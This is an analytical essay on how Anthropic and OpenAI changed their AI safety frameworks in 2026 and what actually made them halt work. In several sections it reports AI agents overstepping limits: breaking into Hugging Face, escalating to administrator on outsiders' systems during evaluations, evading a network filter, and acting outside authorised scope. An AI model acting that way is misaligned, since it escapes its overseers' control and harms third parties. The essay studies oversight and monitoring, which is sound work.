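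On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and the future models it expected. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in an amended prospectus for the company's sale of shares. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner observed that both statements can be true, because the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research and the system card concerns a single model.

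The announcement counts against the suspicion that Anthropic had narrowed the threshold to avoid crossing it, since a company with that aim could have waited for proof from a finished model. But a company has other reasons to disclose this in a prospectus, because it must warn investors about risks and some investors will see this risk as good news.

Under the commitment that Anthropic dropped in February, such a finding would have barred it from going further until the required safeguards were in place. Under version 3.4, the finding requires a delay only in the two situations involving competitors. Anthropic probably meets the lead condition's requirement that it will soon develop a highly capable model. It would also need clear evidence that no competitor was about to do the same, which would be hard to find with OpenAI releasing models such as Astra. In April, Anthropic had added a sentence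 saying it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and it announced a delay in November.

OpenAI's position is less settled. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* attributed the rewrite to models approaching or reaching critical thresholds in a framework that mostly dated from 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI now required close monitoring of reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

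A company that learns this should change its rules. But OpenAI announced the rewrite while it was deciding whether Astra was Critical, so readers learned that the top level was about to change just as a model reached it. Two weeks later, OpenAI applied the existing framework to Astra, which was better than switching rules in the middle of a decision.

It was also unclear who would rewrite the rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

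OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December, so the April 2025 text is probably still in force, but the company's practice has changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before it is released to the public. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access. These measures could slow or stop a model earlier than the published rule for High requires, but OpenAI can change them without amending its framework.

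### Whether a single red line would have held

The critics can point out that, under pressure, Anthropic gave up the general pause in version 3.0 but kept the upgrades, promising to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards. Graduated levels also give a company many details to adjust, such as the safety margin, the list of thieves its security must stop, or the meaning of a threshold. Anthropic didn't cite competition for most of its smaller changes, and even a developer with no rivals might have narrowed the ASL-3 security requirements to meet them in time for a launch.

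Yet the part of the policy most like a red line was the general pause, which Anthropic dropped under competitive pressure. Mowshowitz endorsed another commenter's description that Anthropic had "stopped pretending to have red lines at which they will unilaterally pause." If Anthropic had instead written a single sentence in 2023 promising to stop at a certain ability, with no levels around it, it would have faced the same competitors in 2026, and the same board could have deleted the sentence in one vote. A single promise is more conspicuous, so breaking it might hurt the company more. But Anthropic dropped its pause in public and went ahead, although most of the mainstream coverage described it as abandoning or walking back its core safety promises.

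Competition therefore explains the loss of the pause better than it explains the narrowing of the levels. A red line would probably have been harder to change in small steps, because it has fewer parts to adjust. Neither design protects a halt while the company that has to stop also controls the rule and its competitors can continue. A regulator's rule would change both conditions, as one did for Larch.

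Anthropic's behavior towards such a rule is the best available test of its explanation. A company that gave up its pause only because of competitors should welcome a law that can stop all of them. Anthropic has accepted in principle that outsiders should judge safety arguments. Amodei then set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Mowshowitz reported that Amodei meant them as a minimum and opposed any broad override of state laws. But Calvin had objected in October that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and set an "enormously high bar" for the federal government to block a company's systems. A law on those terms would also bind Anthropic's competitors, but it might rarely stop any of them.

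## What did make developers halt in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic halted some part of their work at least nine times between April and November 2026. A capability level clearly contributed to only one of these halts. Most of the others came after a model did something its developer didn't want, and in the rest the company held back without citing a threshold or an accident.

| Halt in 2026 | What set it off | Kind of trigger | What lifted it |
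|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from the public (April) | Skill at exploiting software flaws | Company's choice | Public release of a model of the same class on 9 June |
| OpenAI withdraws staff access to a long-running model (by 20 July) | Unwanted actions during internal use | Behaviour | New tests, alignment work and monitoring |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks (summer) | Hugging Face attack | Incident | Hardened systems and wider monitoring |
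| OpenAI pauses some Astra work and its largest training run (August) | Hugging Face attack; possible Critical rating | Incident and capability level | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments (summer) | Probably its models' break-ins during evaluations | Incident | Not announced |
| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models (September) | Agents getting past restrictions | Incident | No end date announced |
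| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Tests of whether it stayed within its authority | Behaviour | Still on hold on 18 November |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model (November) | Wish for better security and alignment | Company's choice | Due to end in January if Anthropic is satisfied |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models (November) | Poor detection of misuse | Company's choice | Will end when detection improves |

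### Halts over what a model could do

In April, Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the company's record, Anthropic said a public release would be too dangerous because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The thresholds Anthropic has mainly assessed concern weapons and AI research, so probably no safety level required this decision.

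On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. It still restricts the Mythos line, and in November only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.2. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding these models back.

A safety level clearly played a part only in August, when OpenAI paused some of its Astra work because the model might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI held its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August, apparently because of both that possibility and the Hugging Face attack. In the meantime, it did smaller runs to see how its models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

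### Halts over what a model did

OpenAI had withdrawn a model from its own staff earlier in the summer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the model, which was trained to keep working on a task for a long time. That persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control.

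After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first stopped all work in its research clusters that let a frontier model execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored restricted code execution, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one to decide which could resume. During the two-week training pause, it strengthened these systems and had testers attack them. Fortune called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. The earlier withdrawal had stopped staff from using a model, which is a smaller step than stopping training.

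Anthropic suggested at the time that it did not need such a pause, claiming that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). That claim was hard to reconcile with the evidence. According to Freedom Bunker, in late July the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic also disclosed in its share prospectus that four of its models had gained access to outsiders' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials and changed settings.

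On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused the reinforcement learning environments it considered riskier. The break-ins most likely caused these pauses.

OpenAI's September pause was broader than its August one, covering both training and evaluation of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, the pause was a response to incidents rather than to a model reaching a capability level.

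OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It doesn't appear to have announced when that happened, though by 30 November it was writing about the pause in the past tense. Outsiders therefore can't work out how long the pause lasted or check what ended it.

OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In November, OpenAI cited it as an example of a model it was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. By then 51 days had passed since the report, compared with the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and that model's release, so a test of what a model would do had delayed a product for longer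 than the Critical level had.

This hold may have ended with the launch of a replacement. HK01's *ChatGPT面世4周年 OpenAI拋出震撼底線* linked to a headline saying that OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra and reached a self-improvement threshold for the first time. A headline is weak evidence, but if this one is right, OpenAI again announced a new threshold together with a launch.

### Why incidents led to pauses

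A developer can avoid a pause at a threshold by having its safeguards approved (S) before the model crosses (C). An incident is different because it shows that the safeguards in use that day weren't good enough. If the developer discovers the incident on date I and waits until it has better ones, the pause lasts

S − I

and this is always more than zero, because S can't come before I. The developer can still cut the pause short by judging its repairs leniently, or refuse to pause at all. But it can't say that it was ready.

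Incidents still aren't a good basis for deciding when to stop. Agents had already broken into Hugging Face by the time OpenAI paused, and testing for dangerous abilities was meant to let developers act before anyone got hurt. Defenders can also point out that the table leaves out pauses that good preparation made unnecessary, such as any OpenAI might have needed in biology.

Still, most of the halts in 2026 concerned what a model would do, which capability levels don't measure. Hubinger had distinguished in 2023 between testing whether a model could do something and testing whether it ever would, and companies mostly built their levels on the first kind of test. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". According to Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent*, Altman said in September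 that the older safety policies came from a period when people worried mainly about releasing a finished model.

### The delay that no incident prompted

Anthropic's November delay is the hardest of the nine to interpret. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the delay would last at least six weeks and was mainly meant to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had caused it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

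The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that, at the same time, Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It was also holding back general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers got better at catching misuse. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, with no end date, and was moving more than 100 others.

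Some observers didn't believe the explanation. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker said Anthropic had missed its schedule by six weeks and relabelled the delay as "heroic moral restraint". The timing is some evidence against this. Anthropic had disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its prospectus in late October, saying it wanted better protection against theft of the weights, and a company has good reason to be careful about what it tells investors in a prospectus. But as Freedom Bunker describes it, the prospectus gave only the security reason, and Amodei added alignment a month later.

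Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened after the announcement. Investors would probably have sold if they had thought the delay would badly damage the company. But they may also have been reacting to other news, so one morning's trading is weak evidence about what the delay cost.

Anthropic does fairly well on the test of whether a developer bore a delay it could have avoided. It said how long the delay would last and what it was for, and it moved staff to do the work. But it published no standard that it has to meet by January, only a promise to extend the delay if it isn't satisfied. Readers won't be able to tell whether pretraining resumes because the security is good enough or because six weeks have passed. Competitors also kept going, with Google releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

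### The threshold that did not cause the delay

Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its AI research threshold, which its policy had originally described as compressing two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The announcement can't have triggered the delay, which was already in the October prospectus, although Anthropic may have expected the finding by then.

Freedom Bunker reported that METR, looking at the same question from outside, found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 ("nearly twice as fast", according to The Straits Times). METR estimated that perhaps 80% of the speedup came from AI, Freedom Bunker reported.

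This sounds like the twofold mark in the policy, but the two comparisons use different starting points. Let g be the pace of progress in METR's baseline period divided by the pace from 2018 to 2024. If Anthropic is now going twice as fast as in METR's baseline, it is going

2 × g

times as fast as in the policy's. If progress in 2024 and 2025 was at least as fast as in the years before, g is 1 or more and the result meets the mark. If g was 1.5, for instance, Anthropic would be moving at three times the policy's baseline.

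The effect of AI alone is smaller. Suppose the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI the rate would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. On METR's baseline, that would not have met a threshold based only on AI's contribution. Since April, however, Anthropic's policy has counted the overall growth of AI's abilities, so METR's finding supports what Anthropic told its investors.

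The support is limited because METR measured progress at one company and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Readers have to trust METR's summary of material they can't see.

### A waiting period that safeguards cannot shorten

Amodei's main proposal for this danger is a law that would make a company that had trained a much more powerful model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety work.

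The effect depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose Alder would need R days to develop its next model with the model it has now, and a newly trained model makes the work s times faster. If Alder has to wait W days before using the new model, it works at the old speed during the wait and at the new speed afterwards. As long as W is less than R, the next model takes

W + (R − W)/s

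days. With R at 240 days, the results are:

| Wait before using the new model | Days to the next model if research doubles in speed | Days if it becomes ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 24 |
| 14 days | 127 | 37 |
| 60 days | 150 | 78 |
| 90 days | 165 | 105 |

If a new model only doubles the speed of research, Anthropic's 14-day wait adds about a week. The wait matters much more when research accelerates sharply, because the next model still takes at least as long as the wait, however fast research becomes. A 90-day wait would allow about four generations of models a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait 26, which is hardly a limit. Amodei has said Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

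A fixed wait differs from a conditional pause because the developer can't end it early by adding safeguards. It also isn't quite a stopping point, because it ends on schedule whatever anyone learns about the model. Alder could do nothing about safety for all 90 days and then continue. An agency that could extend the wait would change this only if it were willing to do so.

The time would still be useful if people spent it studying the model. Even 14 days would be far more than the three Apollo Research had with Astra, if the company gave outsiders access from the start.

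A company could weaken the rule in two obvious ways. Anthropic's version applies to models that "advance the frontier", and someone has to decide which ones do. A company could train a series of slightly better models and argue that none was a large enough step. OpenAI met this problem when its models approached High in biology through small improvements. The exemption for safety work also depends on telling it apart from capability work, which was already difficult under OpenAI's 2023 framework.

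Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the regulator the proposal's single point of failure, arguing that Amodei had thought a lot about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thought that rules requiring many lawyers to follow would protect the leading companies. Other critics noted that the law would bind American developers but not Chinese ones. Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a single 90-day wait could use up a quarter to half of it. This is an upper estimate because a company can keep working with its older model while it waits.

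On the other side, more than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. To people who want a ban, a waiting period only slows down work that shouldn't happen at all.

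Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. This is the plainest promise to stop that the company has made since it dropped its general pause in February, but he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind.

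### Thresholds that every company would share

OpenAI published a rival proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, set out the principles that there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

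The threshold principle extends graduated safety levels to the whole industry. A developer that shows its safeguards can continue, so each threshold is an upgrade point or a conditional pause. Sharing the thresholds would address the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its unilateral pause, because a careful company would no longer fall behind a careless one. OpenAI made the same argument from its own experience, saying that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing what standards other laboratories followed.

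The limit relative to people goes further. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding, and that society has to decide how far is too far. Under such a limit, good safeguards alone wouldn't be enough to continue, but OpenAI also says that the limits can rise as confidence in safety techniques grows. A developer with better safeguards could therefore argue for a higher limit, which would turn the stopping point back into an upgrade point. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as calling the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

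The details depend on a measure called perplexity, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it on 22 November in an essay called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the whole text a probability P, and the text has N tokens, its perplexity is

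P^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower number means better prediction. According to HK01, perplexity is attractive because it can continue to show progress in pretraining, whereas new models quickly reach the top of most tests.

It could also answer the objection that a ladder covers only the dangers somebody thought of, because a threshold based on general ability doesn't depend on anyone naming the danger first.

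Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki admitted that laboratories have trouble comparing their figures and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

Perplexity figures are hard to compare partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose Alder's and Birch's models each assign the same 100-word passage a probability of 2^−600, but Alder's model divides it into 100 tokens and Birch's into 200. Alder's perplexity is then 2^6, or 64, and Birch's is 2^3, or 8, although the two models predict the passage equally well. The companies could correct for this by measuring per character on an agreed text, but they would have to keep the text secret, or a model could learn it.

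The other weakness, which is harder to correct, is that perplexity mainly tracks pretraining, whereas OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were largely about reinforcement learning and what agents did with tools. A company could make a model much better at long, independent tasks without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI does want to use other evaluations alongside perplexity, and those would have to detect the abilities that caused most of the problems.

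OpenAI suggests that the test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the model. This could be demanding, because OpenAI had found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. A strict rule that each new model must be at least as easy to monitor as the last would have blocked Astra, OpenAI's own flagship. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Pachocki wanted developers to agree in advance on the monitoring improvements they would need before each threshold. Doing so would set the standard before a model crossed the threshold, which OpenAI failed to do for its Critical level.

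OpenAI did not say where the first threshold would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it, and it left the role of governments open. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reported that an earlier OpenAI policy paper had said international safety standards would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements. Amodei welcomed the publication of the perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure, but he doesn't think self-regulation is enough. He wants government agencies or licensed testers to be able to block training or deployment, and a refusal from one of them would be a true stopping point.

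### Making the case before training continues

OpenAI has also begun to change what its staff have to show before they train a model. On 29 September it published guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on them. Under the guidelines, the argument rests on training the model to behave well, containing it if it doesn't, and monitoring it throughout.

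Some of the guidelines respond directly to that summer's failures. Under these guidelines, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits on this beyond which work can't proceed. They should also keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. A monitoring system should be able to pause a run automatically before it causes harm.

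This is close to what Campos asked for in 2023, when he compared AI developers with the operators of nuclear plants. A defender of scaling policies had objected that evidence of safety might come only from the scaling that such a rule forbids. Safety cases for training avoid part of this problem. Before training a model, Alder can show that its sandbox (the isolated system in which the model runs) withstands attacks from its existing models, though it can't show how the new model will behave. OpenAI recommends testing its sandboxes with saved versions of models that are still in training, because these are more like the model the sandbox has to contain. Even these versions are weaker attackers than the finished model will be.

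OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new abilities bring new complications. The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. The safety reviews OpenAI described in November also cover later stages, but OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" look at the decisions. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Officer now signs off on a risk assessment before each more powerful training run, and Amodei wants the law to require such assessments from every frontier developer.

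When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, a capability threshold lets training continue until a test gives a warning, while a requirement for an approved safety case delays training until someone has made a convincing argument that it is safe. This pause is still conditional, because the developer can end it by improving its safeguards, but it begins before there is any sign of danger.

The Hugging Face attack is useful for comparing the proposals. A waiting period would not have prevented it, because the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, not developing a new model. A perplexity threshold might not have helped unless the model being evaluated had crossed it. A safety case would have required OpenAI to justify its containment, and its decision not to monitor the model, before the evaluation began. That might have exposed the mistake, but the staff judging the argument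 would have been the same staff who had underestimated the model. In August they strengthened the company's network controls and decided that their largest training run could restart, but on 20 September an agent got past a network filter.
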